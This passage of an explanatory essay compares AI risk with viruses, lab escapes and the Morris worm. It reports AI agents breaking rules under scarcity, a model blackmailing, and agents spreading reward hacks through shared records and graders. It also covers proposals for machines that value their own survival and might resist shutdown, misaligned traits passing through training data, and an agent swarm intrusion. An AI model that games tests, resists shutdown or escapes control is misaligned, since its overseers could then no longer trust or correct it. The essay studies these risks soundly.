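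The message told the agent what a guilty person would want to do, so part of the effect may come from the instruction. To check this, Mohammadi and Yavari compared the guilt system with similar directives in the initial prompt. With Qwen under scarcity, the guilt system led to 6.9 violations per game and the prompt alone to 20.8. With Gemini the difference was almost nil, 8.2 against 8.5, and when power was plentiful the prompt alone did better. Some agents that knew about guilt in advance planned to break the rule first and make up for it later. A number and a few sentences can therefore have some of the effects of guilt, whether or not the model feels it, but not reliably.

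### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton proposed at a conference in August 2025 that AI systems should be made to care about us, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. He expects a superintelligence to have a strong desire to survive and gain control, and he doesn't expect people to be able to control it. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said in a remark quoted in American University's *Hinton and AI*. According to Fortune (2025), the only case he could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother.

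Evolution gave mothers this instinct, so LeCun and Zador's argument about dominance also implies that machines won't have it by default. Developers would have to train it in, and the resulting system might act caring only in situations like the ones it was trained on, much as the agent in the coin experiment seemed to want the coin.

Caring about someone is also different from obeying them. A good mother takes scissors away from a toddler who wants to keep them. A superintelligence that cared about us might stop us from switching it off because it thought we needed looking after. Hinton could reply that we will lose control anyway, and that a kind system that overrules us is much better than an indifferent one. That is reasonable if he is right about control, but people who still hope to keep control have good reason to want a different sort of system.

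The proposal also depends less on emotion than the word "maternal" suggests. A stable functional goal of looking after people would protect us whether or not the system had feelings, though feelings might help to keep that goal stable, as they seem to in human parents.

### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving machines a stake in their own survival. They argued that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. Living things survive through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as body temperature within a safe range. According to the blog SelfAwarePatterns (2019), a machine built this way would monitor its own internal state and have an "artificial equivalent of feeling."

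This idea is attractive because things could go well or badly for such a machine, which might give it some basis for understanding harm to others. Zare also thinks real character requires a body to regulate, a continuous history, and a sense of self. But Zare acknowledges that a system could have all three and still organize itself around indefensible goals.

The proposal deliberately builds in the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro feared would arise by accident. Unlike the coffee robot, whose incentive to stay on ends once it delivers the coffee, a machine that values its own survival always has a reason to resist being switched off, unless it values something else more. LeCun and Zador's reassurance that AI has no survival instinct wouldn't apply to such a machine.

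The survival game suggests that this conflict could be serious. In Mohammadi and Yavari's tests without the guilt system, Qwen tapped the forbidden grid an average of 19.7 times per game even when its agents had enough power to survive without it, and 31.3 times when power was scarce. Scarcity substantially increased harmful behavior in nearly half of the 11 models. Others, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never tapped the grid even under pressure, so a survival goal doesn't have to override everything else. The tests used older models that were following a prompt and had no body to maintain. Still, a designer who adds a survival goal would need to show that concern for people outweighs it when resources run short.

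### If emotions matter but aren't necessary

Removing an AI system's emotion-like states isn't enough to make it safe, because its goal may still be dangerous. Removing all of them could also do harm, since weakening Sonnet 4.5's nervousness made it more likely to blackmail.

Monitoring these states could still be useful. Anthropic suggests treating a spike in desperation as an early warning that a model's output needs closer scrutiny. But a low reading wouldn't show that the model was safe, because a system can pursue a harmful goal calmly. Developers would still need to check the model's goals and limit what it can do.

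## How do viruses and computer worms get out of control without minds?

The coffee robot and Mythos 5 had functional goals, but a single virus barely has any. It is a set of genetic instructions in a protein shell, and it drifts until it touches a cell it can enter. The cell then follows the instructions and makes more viruses. Nothing in this process compares options or tries another route when one fails, so a virus isn't an agent.

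A virus can get out of control because it is a replicator, something that makes copies of itself. Each copy can lead to more copies, so their number can grow fast enough to start an outbreak before people respond. Copying also introduces small errors, so the copies vary. When people attack them with a drug or a vaccine, any variants that happen to survive produce the next generation, which makes the outbreak harder to end.

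### Doubling every three days

The reproduction number, or R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. Suppose R is 2 and each generation takes three days. One case leads to 2 new cases on day 3, then 4 on day 6 and 8 on day 9. The tenth generation, on day 30, has 2¹⁰ new cases, or about 1,000. The twentieth, on day 60, has about a million.

This growth is easy to underestimate. By day 30 the outbreak has caused about 2,000 cases, which a large city could cope with. But 99.9 percent of the cases it will cause by day 60 are still to come.

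If R is 0.9, by contrast, 100 cases lead to 90, then 81, then 73, and the outbreak dies out. A fairly small change can make the difference between the two outcomes. If an infected person meets ten people and infects one in five of them, R is 2. If isolation cuts the average number of meetings from 10 to 4.5, R falls to 0.9.

Control therefore means pushing R below 1, and it has to happen early. Suppose that health officials bring R down from 2 to 0.9 and keep it there. How many people still fall ill depends on when they start:

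| R falls to 0.9 on | New cases in that generation | Further cases before the outbreak ends |
|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | 32 | About 290 |
| Day 30 | About 1,000 | About 9,200 |
| Day 60 | About 1 million | About 9.4 million |

The measures are the same in every row, but delaying them from day 30 to day 60 makes the remaining outbreak about a thousand times larger. Real outbreaks eventually slow down as they run out of people to infect, which this calculation leaves out. R is also an average, and a few cases can cause most of the spread. During the 2003 epidemic of SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), WHO warned in its *Disease Outbreak News* that a single case in an unprepared hospital could start a new outbreak.

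### Three escapes from custody

The last known natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The World Health Organization was about to certify that the disease was gone when Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill on August 11, 1978. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. A doctor mistook her rash for a drug reaction, and nobody diagnosed smallpox until August 24. She died on September 11.

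Health officials traced, isolated and vaccinated her close contacts. Her mother was vaccinated on the day of the diagnosis and still developed smallpox two weeks later, but she had a mild case and recovered. Nobody else caught it.

The British government asked Professor R. A. Shooter to lead an investigation. In *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, Shooter (1980) had no doubt that the strain came from the laboratory but could not say how it had reached Parker. A court later dismissed a case against the university, and the escape remained unexplained.

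Another photographer in the same department had caught smallpox in 1966. Shooter thought the laboratory was the likely source then too, although it was too late to be sure. That time, more than two months passed before anyone recognized the disease, and 73 people caught it. The comparison isn't exact, because the 1966 strain was milder, which may have made it easier to miss. But the difference between 73 cases and two is what we would expect from a much slower response.

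SARS also escaped after people had brought it under control. According to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*, the 2003 epidemic infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. Later that year, one laboratory worker in Singapore and another in Taiwan separately caught the virus, but neither infected anyone else.

The next escape, in Beijing, spread further. A 26-year-old researcher at the National Institute of Virology became ill in March 2004. Her mother, who had cared for her, died, and a nurse fell ill. *SARS Update* (2004), from the US public health agency CDC, linked five more cases to close contact with the nurse. CIDRAP News' *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reported that a second researcher at the institute also fell ill, bringing the total to nine cases.

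The Chinese authorities reported the outbreak on April 22, closed the institute the next day, and traced and quarantined contacts. No new cases appeared after April 29. According to the WHO statement in USINFO's *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004), neither researcher was known to have experimented with the live virus. By then, investigators had found no single source or mistake that explained the infections.

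The third escape involved rabbit calicivirus, which kills European rabbits. Australia had an estimated 300 million of these rabbits by 1995, all descended from animals that European settlers had introduced. CSIRO, the national science agency, planned to release the virus in 1998 and was testing it on Wardang Island, 4 kilometers off the coast.

Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, reconstructed what happened instead:

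- **September 23, 1995:** The virus began to spread between rabbit pens on the island.
- **September 24:** A rabbit outside the quarantine area probably caught it.
- **October 1:** The virus probably reached the mainland.
- **October 12:** Someone found the first mainland rabbit with a confirmed infection.
- **October 22 at the latest:** The virus had reached two places more than 300 kilometers from the island.

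The scientists tried to stop it. Meat & Livestock Australia's *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island through Mainland* (1996) describes their emergency plan, under which they poisoned the island's rabbits and fumigated and tore up their burrows. The last active case on the island was on October 19, but by then the virus had reached the mainland, probably carried by blowflies. By December it was in Queensland, where *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004) reports that it advanced by at least 91 kilometers a month. Rabbit numbers fell by 60 percent nationwide.

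The Australian scientists noticed faster than the doctors in Birmingham did. They found an infected rabbit outside the quarantine area on September 29, about five days after the first rabbit there had probably caught the virus. In Birmingham, the diagnosis came 13 days after Parker's first symptoms.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the virus spreads. Smallpox usually takes 10 to 12 days to produce symptoms, so 13 days gave it time for about one more generation. Calicivirus kills a rabbit within one to two and a half days, so it could go through two or more generations in five days. Smallpox vaccine also generally works if given within three days of exposure, so doctors can still protect people who have already been exposed. Officials can ask a smallpox patient's relatives to stay at home, but they can't quarantine the flies that spread calicivirus.

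The rabbit virus was the only one of the three that nobody managed to stop. Its escape embarrassed the institutions involved but was hardly a disaster for Australia, which wanted fewer rabbits and officially released the virus in 1996. A virus that killed people would have caused a catastrophe if it had spread the same way over those few weeks.

### The Morris worm

Computer programs can spread in much the same way. The computer scientist Eugene Spafford defined a worm as a program that runs independently and can send a fully working version of itself to other machines. On the evening of November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released one onto the internet.

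According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to show that network security was poor. He meant the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing, so it had to use very little of each computer's time. To keep copies from piling up, he had the worm check whether each computer already had one. But he worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one.

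Robert Morris had badly underestimated how often his worm would try to infect the same machine. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. At that rate, an already infected machine that let in every seventh attempt would have collected about 32 extra copies. Computers all over the country slowed down or crashed under the load.

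Morris realized what was happening and called a friend at Harvard, who posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm at 3:34 a.m. The network was so clogged that the message took well over 24 hours to get through. Many sites had also disconnected their machines to protect them, which blocked both the worm and the repairs. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at 9 that night.

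Morris had made the program hard to detect and read so that other programmers couldn't easily stop it. The clogged network, which he hadn't planned, delayed them too. The worm also spread fast. To get from one machine to 2,000 in ten hours, for example, the number of infected machines would have needed to double about every 55 minutes.

A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network thought the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers. People often give a higher figure of 6,000, a tenth of the internet. GAO (1989), the auditing agency of the US Congress, traced that figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which someone then applied to all of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet.

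The worm was gone from most sites within two days and did no lasting damage, although experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have made it erase files. A court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

This worm is a less pure example than smallpox because there was a mind behind it. Morris wanted it to spread, and he thought of the one-in-seven rule because he could anticipate what other programmers would do. But he didn't want the computers to crash, and he couldn't stop them from crashing once he had changed his mind. The program had no desires. It kept copying itself because its instructions made it do so, and it would have run the same way if Morris had forgotten about it.

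### Surviving the countermeasures

Programmers could stop the Morris worm quickly partly because its copies didn't evolve. The copies all relied on the same few flaws in other software, so a repair that worked against one worked against the rest. Living replicators are harder to get rid of because their copies differ.

Australia's rabbits are also replicators, and they got out of control after a landowner introduced them for hunting in 1859. In the 1950s, CSIRO introduced myxomatosis, a viral disease that killed millions of them. But some rabbits happened to have genes that helped them survive it. Their descendants inherited those genes, and the population recovered. PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia* reports that calicivirus, which arrived later, killed up to 98 percent of rabbits in dry areas, and that rabbits began to develop resistance to it in the 2000s.

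Some made-up numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose that one rabbit in 1,000 is resistant, and that an outbreak kills 98 percent of ordinary rabbits but only 50 percent of resistant ones. A resistant rabbit is then 25 times as likely to survive. If both kinds breed equally well between outbreaks and their young take after them, the resistant share grows like this:

| After | Share of rabbits that are resistant |
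|---|---|
| No outbreaks | 0.1% |
| One outbreak | 2.4% |
| Two outbreaks | 38% |
| Three outbreaks | 94% |

The rabbits became resistant to the virus through blind selection, in which variants become common just because they survive and get copied. This happened without any rabbit working out how to resist the virus or anyone choosing which rabbits would breed. The countermeasure itself selects for resistance, and a more lethal one can select more strongly, as long as it leaves some survivors. From the outside, this can look like planning, because the population seems to find a way around each new obstacle. Someone using Dennett's intentional stance might even say that the rabbits' genes "want" to survive.

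Selection acts on the virus as well. Schwensow and colleagues studied viruses from rabbits that had died at one site in South Australia over many years. The virus behind each outbreak was seldom closely related to those from earlier years, which suggests that it kept dying out there and returning from elsewhere. They argue that selection in these conditions favors variants that reach new groups of rabbits first. Eliminating such a virus in one place isn't enough to control it.

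One strain can also replace another. CSIRO's *Biological control of rabbits* reports that scientists identified a new strain of calicivirus in Australia in 2015, and that within 18 months it had spread across the continent and become dominant. It cut rabbit numbers by an estimated 60 percent on average.

### LeCun's virus

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun pointed out that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He meant to reassure people that machines could be stopped.

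Intelligence doesn't make anyone invulnerable. A brilliant machine in a single building needs electricity and cooling, and a person with no idea how it thinks could cut off both. Since something with no intelligence can defeat something very intelligent, lacking a mind doesn't by itself make an AI safe.

LeCun's remark is much more reassuring about a single machine than about a system with copies in many places. A virus can easily kill one rabbit, but after many decades, two viruses haven't rid Australia of rabbits. Engineers who fought a rogue system with a self-copying program could also lose control of that program, as Morris lost control of his worm.

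### From viruses to AI

Natural epidemics show most clearly that a process without a mind can cause harm beyond human control. Smallpox killed people for centuries before anyone could stop it. The escapes were less severe, since officials contained the outbreaks in Birmingham and Beijing and programmers got rid of the worm. But they are relevant to Andreessen's argument that AI is safe because people build, own and control it. The laboratories held their viruses securely enough to study them and employed people who understood them, and Morris wrote all of his worm himself, yet the viruses escaped and the worm got out of his control.

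Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, wrote that AI is probably least likely to become dangerous the way it does in films, by becoming self-aware and rebelling. He considered computer viruses and worms to be hazardous software already, and thought that giving them real intelligence would be disastrous. His greatest concern, however, was AI that people make malicious on purpose, where the desire to do harm comes from those people.

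Viruses are dangerous because they copy themselves, and a virus that couldn't do so would harm a cell or two at most. Other things without minds, such as rocks, don't spread at all, so none of this shows that AI is dangerous.

LeCun and Zador could add that viruses spread well because evolution has selected them for it over a very long time, while AI has no such history. The Morris worm is a partial counterexample, since it had no evolutionary history and Morris wrote it in about a month. People can therefore design software that spreads. But software lacks this ability unless someone builds it in or the system acquires it some other way, and most software never copies itself unless instructed to.

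Anyone who argues from viruses to AI therefore has to show that AI systems can spread in a similar way, or that they can get ahead of the people trying to stop them in some other way. The coffee robot never copied itself, but it could get ahead of people by working out in advance that someone might switch it off.

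## Do AI systems spread or evolve the way pathogens do?

Rabbit calicivirus both spread and evolved, while the Morris worm only spread. An AI system that could spread would be a problem, and one that could also evolve would be a much harder problem. A habit such as cheating could also pass from one AI system to another even if no system copied itself.

### Does competition favor selfish AI?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between armies is already a form of natural selection. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

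- **Variation:** individuals differ from each other.
- **Retention:** new versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread more than others.

The three conditions don't require DNA. Web browsers meet them, and Hendrycks described how Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome until Microsoft built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. AI systems also meet them, because companies offer many different models, build new ones from old ones, and drop the ones nobody uses.

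Hendrycks expects harmful traits to spread among AI agents. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agents have every option that the first company's agents have, plus some illegal ones, so he expects them to do better and other companies to copy them. Agents that deceive people, gain power or talk their overseers out of switching them off would also tend to last longer.

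Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, but he doesn't mean that the agent has selfish intentions. A male lion often kills cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner. The lion doesn't need to know this for his genes to spread. An AI agent could likewise behave as if it wanted to survive only because agents that behaved otherwise had disappeared.

As a made-up example, suppose that 1 percent of agents have the looser rule about the law, and that companies copy them 10 percent more often than other agents in each generation. After 48 generations, about half of all agents would have the looser rule. In humans, 48 generations would take more than a thousand years. At one AI generation a week, they would take less than a year, and Hendrycks thinks that several AI generations could eventually fit into a few minutes.

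If scandals instead put customers off, so that companies copy the looser agents 10 percent less often, the same calculation leaves only about one agent in 16,000 with the looser rule after 48 generations. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so to predict whether AI will become selfish, we also need to know what gets an agent copied.

### Breeding and blind selection

In 2024 the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made this the center of *The Selfish Machine?*, their reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing the ones that attacked people, or at least not breeding from them. In the wild, an animal that grabs food and fights off rivals tends to have more offspring, but under domestication the owner decides which animals breed.

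Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped and breeds on its own. By this standard, today's AI is domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 didn't produce it by competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Critics accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in a broad sense, which includes dog breeding, to show that AI evolves, and then in a narrow sense, which covers only blind selection, to predict that AI will become selfish. I think this objection works against the general claim that evolution makes things selfish. It doesn't refute his example of the two companies, because people can knowingly choose agents that break rules if those agents make money.

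Boudry and Friederich answer that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators impose standards. Nuclear power has also become safer. But a plane crash is obvious, whereas an AI agent that cheats on a task can appear to have done it well, so customers may reward the cheating without knowing it.

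They concede that regulating AI may be harder than regulating reactors, because AI has so many uses and even its developers don't understand how it works inside. Farmers likewise bred crops for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes, and now and then a potato variety turned out to be poisonous.

Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. An army could breed them to kill, much as people have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich argue only against the idea that AI will become selfish without anyone choosing it. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems that competed for computing power and money could be a grave danger.

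A clever system might also act tame while its breeders were watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so this can't explain how selection made it selfish. That is correct, but the motive could come from something other than selection. The coffee robot had no evolutionary history, yet it had a reason to avoid being switched off. Boudry and Friederich set that argument aside as outside their paper's scope, so even if they are right, they have ruled out only one way an AI could come to protect itself.

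### Many breeders, cleverer animals

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction, but Müller and colleagues think AI is moving toward the dangerous ecosystem scenarios.

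One of their reasons is that nobody controls the breeding centrally. When a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), anyone can copy and modify the model. The company may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at hacking.

Boudry answers that selection isn't blind just because there are many breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers, for example, shaped their crops deliberately without a central plan. He thinks the breeders' varied aims make it less likely that all AI will end up selfish. He also thinks that if a criminal breeds an AI system for hacking, the harm still comes from a human intention.

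He is probably right about AI systems on average, but a single dangerous strain is enough to cause an outbreak. A dangerous program that could copy itself might reach people anywhere, unlike a vicious dog, which can bite only the people near it.

The other main objection concerns the traits people select for. Farmers breed cows for milk, and producing more milk doesn't help a cow escape. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which Müller and colleagues describe as "closing the very gap that enables human control." Boudry replies that chess programs got better without getting harder to control. But chess programs only plan moves on a board, while the skills that make an AI agent useful, such as writing code and finding flaws in software, are also the skills it would need to escape.

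Boudry is right that intelligence doesn't give an AI system a motive to escape, but Müller and colleagues are right that it makes the system harder to contain. Like an animal that wanders off because it can open the gate, a system may escape without any particular wish to leave.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry added in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and that behavioral tests can miss rare disasters. For example, suppose a model does something catastrophic in one job out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 jobs has about a 90 percent chance of missing the problem. If customers then give the model a million jobs a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day.

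In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is a risk but says that every breeder was in the same position until recently. The scale is different, though, because a hidden flaw in a model is present in every copy, not just in one dog.

The two sides also disagree about how close the ecosystem scenario is. Software can evolve without anyone giving it a goal. In Tierra, a simulated world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Some have evolved into parasites, and parasites of parasites. But Tierra runs in a sandbox, cut off from other computers.

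Müller and colleagues think some AI research is getting closer to systems that evolve the way pathogens do. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which consist of fixing software bugs and solving programming problems. An agent has "offspring" mainly by doing well on those tests, so he regards the process as breeding. That seems right for now, but it would stop being true if the agents began to choose the tests.

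Müller and colleagues also cite tests showing that AI systems can copy themselves, including onto other machines, though they acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve.

### The stalemate between malware and its defenders

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He also agrees with Müller and colleagues that any incomplete attempt to wipe out feral AI would select for variants that evade control, much as calicivirus selected for resistant rabbits.

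Boudry doubts that this would be the end of the world. Malicious software is the nearest thing we have to feral AI, and people have been fighting it for decades. A new computer virus spreads until defenders update their software, and then somebody writes another. Neither side has won, and no virus has infected every computer. Boudry expects the same with feral AI, with obedient AI systems hunting down the feral ones. He adds that parasites in nature rarely wipe out their hosts.

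This is one of the better reasons for optimism, because it relies on a long record instead of a thought experiment. But Boudry and Friederich themselves wrote that most computer viruses have no source of variation. People write the new versions, so defenders have had little practice against software that evolves by itself, though Boudry notes that some viruses alter their own code.

A stalemate can also be terrible for the host. Smallpox killed huge numbers of people and calicivirus killed huge numbers of Australia's rabbits, though neither wiped out its host population. So the comparison with parasites is much better evidence against extinction than against catastrophe.

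In a footnote, Boudry mentions an exception to his rule, which is that our ancestors hunted several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks this is a poor guide to AI because those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would have to compete with tame AI. His argument holds only if the tame AI is at least as capable as the feral AI and stays loyal. LeCun made the same assumption about his guardian machines.

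Müller and colleagues had also compared AI to COVID-19, asking whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment." Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for an extremely long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people had known how new diseases pass from animals to humans and could have regulated the risks more strictly. Boudry doubted that anyone could have known all the possible routes, or can know them for AI.

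Despite these disagreements, Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues on the most important policy, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. But he rejects their broader appeal to the precautionary principle, under which governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious harm. He argues that the principle doesn't account for the harm of going without a technology. For example, several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

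### Catching a cheat from a colleague

A cheating agent can influence other agents without copying itself, and this influence is easier to study than feral AI because companies already run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most running the same OpenAI model. Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and main predictions in advance.

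Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Its instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report that the test was wrong. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each other's work, with code marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

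The word "accepted" accounted for some of the cheating. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats still cheated. The agents may have treated acceptance as permission, but they could also see a method that worked in the record.

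Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't yet mark the cheat as accepted, and 82 percent cheated if it did.

The cheating mostly ended with the conversation, rather than lasting the way an infection does. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, at 70 percent compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39 percent compared with 32 percent.

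Some models also seemed immune. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the task, since another study found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. He set one agent to always cheat and 64 to always be honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12 percent.

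Not every cheater copied a neighbor, though the pattern looks like an epidemic. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11 percent of the 191 ordinary agents in each network cheated, or about 21 agents. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, so most of those 21 probably came up with the idea themselves. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, where 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. People catch smallpox only through exposure to the virus, but these agents can start cheating without seeing another agent cheat, so isolating the first case would help less here than it did in Birmingham.

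The gap between 44 and 2 percent may also overstate the effect of contact. On a second problem, every agent followed the rule, which would lower the figure for agents without cheating neighbors whether or not contact mattered. The experiments in which Vaid changed only what the record showed are better evidence that agents influence each other. But they all used programming problems with one faulty test, so we don't know how well the result applies to other work.

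In a Google DeepMind experiment, AI agents worked on proofs and shared a library of what they had learned. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library, and the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

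### Traits that pass through training data

A habit is more worrying if it becomes part of a model than if it ends with the conversation. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers, then trained a "student" model on the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the student chose owls about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training.

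A harmful trait could spread the same way. When the teacher model was misaligned, some student models began to give violent or criminal advice, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same model, or a very similar one. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers slightly changes its weights. If both models started with the same weights, those changes also tend to make the student more like the teacher in other ways, including its preferences among animals. A student built from a different model can learn the same numbers without picking up the trait.

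In this way the trait resembles a virus that can infect only one species. Developers often train new models on text that related models have written, so this restriction limits the trait's spread less than it might seem to. But the trait doesn't cause its own copying. It spreads only when people choose to train one model on the output of another, and they can stop. It is unknown whether Vaid's agents could pass on their cheating like this. He describes the effect of an accepted cheat that enters a training set as an open problem.

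### Swarms and the Morris worm

The technology writer Azeem Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, compared the Morris worm with the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. By his count, the swarm had 1,200 instances of one model. They exchanged thousands of messages and often left information for later instances, so together they could do more than any one could alone. He concluded that the risk doesn't depend on whether AI models have "any agency, volition, consciousness, or moral standing."

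Azhar is right about consciousness, which played no part in what the swarm did to Hugging Face's systems. Whether he is right about agency depends on what the word means. The worm used the same few methods on every machine. The swarm's instances looked for new ways in and built on each other's discoveries, so the swarm had a kind of agency that the worm lacked.

The worm, by contrast, made its own copies. In Azhar's account, know-how passed between the OpenAI instances. He quotes the writer Anusar Farooqui, who calls this cumulative cultural evolution and thinks it has no upper limit. Azhar is more cautious, because the instances were all the same AI and because he has so far seen powerful search and clever recombination from AI systems.

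The Cooperative AI Foundation's analysis of recent incidents gives another reason for caution about the comparison with pathogens. Bad behavior seems to have spread through a swarm of AI agents by way of a message board, but agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have encouraged agents that were already leaning toward cheating.

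The Morris worm was a small program that could run on thousands of ordinary computers, whereas the most capable AI models need expensive hardware, which limits where a copy could run. Azhar expects the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack to cost a tenth as much within a year or two, and perhaps to run on any device, which would make AI more like a worm. He already runs a compressed model on his own Mac in 8 gigabytes of memory.

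### Which parts of the mechanism are there?

| Case | Copying | Transmission | Variation | Blind selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calicivirus | Yes | Yes, between rabbits | Yes | Yes |
| Morris worm | Yes | Yes, between computers | No | No |
| Tierra | Yes | Only inside the simulation | Yes | Yes |
| AI models on the market | People copy them | People distribute them | Yes, mostly by design | Little, since people choose |
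| Vaid's agents | Of the cheat, not the agent | Through the shared record | Yes, agents often wrote their own version | Not shown |
| Subliminal learning | Of the trait, not the whole model | Through training data | Not tested | No, researchers ran the training |
| The swarm that Azhar describes | Of know-how | Through messages | Probably | Not shown |

AI systems in real use vary a lot, and both models and habits can spread. But nobody has found, outside a sandbox, a line of AI systems that reproduce by themselves over many generations, with the best survivors coming to outnumber the rest. On that question, Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument so far.

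However, the line between breeding and blind selection isn't sharp, and Boudry and Friederich themselves say that domestication comes in degrees. In Vaid's teams, no person decided that cheating was acceptable. An automatic check accepted the code, and the other agents copied it. Vaid had set up the check, so in a sense this was still breeding. But a breeder who relies on a faulty test doesn't know what he is breeding for, and developers who train models with automatic graders can be in the same position.

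Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want assessments to cover the system around a model as well as the model itself. In Vaid's experiments, that would have meant examining the shared record, because a test of one agent working alone would have found cheating only 7 percent of the time.

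## Why did runaway nanotechnology never happen, and what does that say about AI?

In the 1980s, some engineers began to worry about mindless, self-copying machines the size of bacteria. Skeptics can point out that forty years later, none exist. Whether this should reassure anyone about AI depends on why these machines don't exist.

### Gray goo

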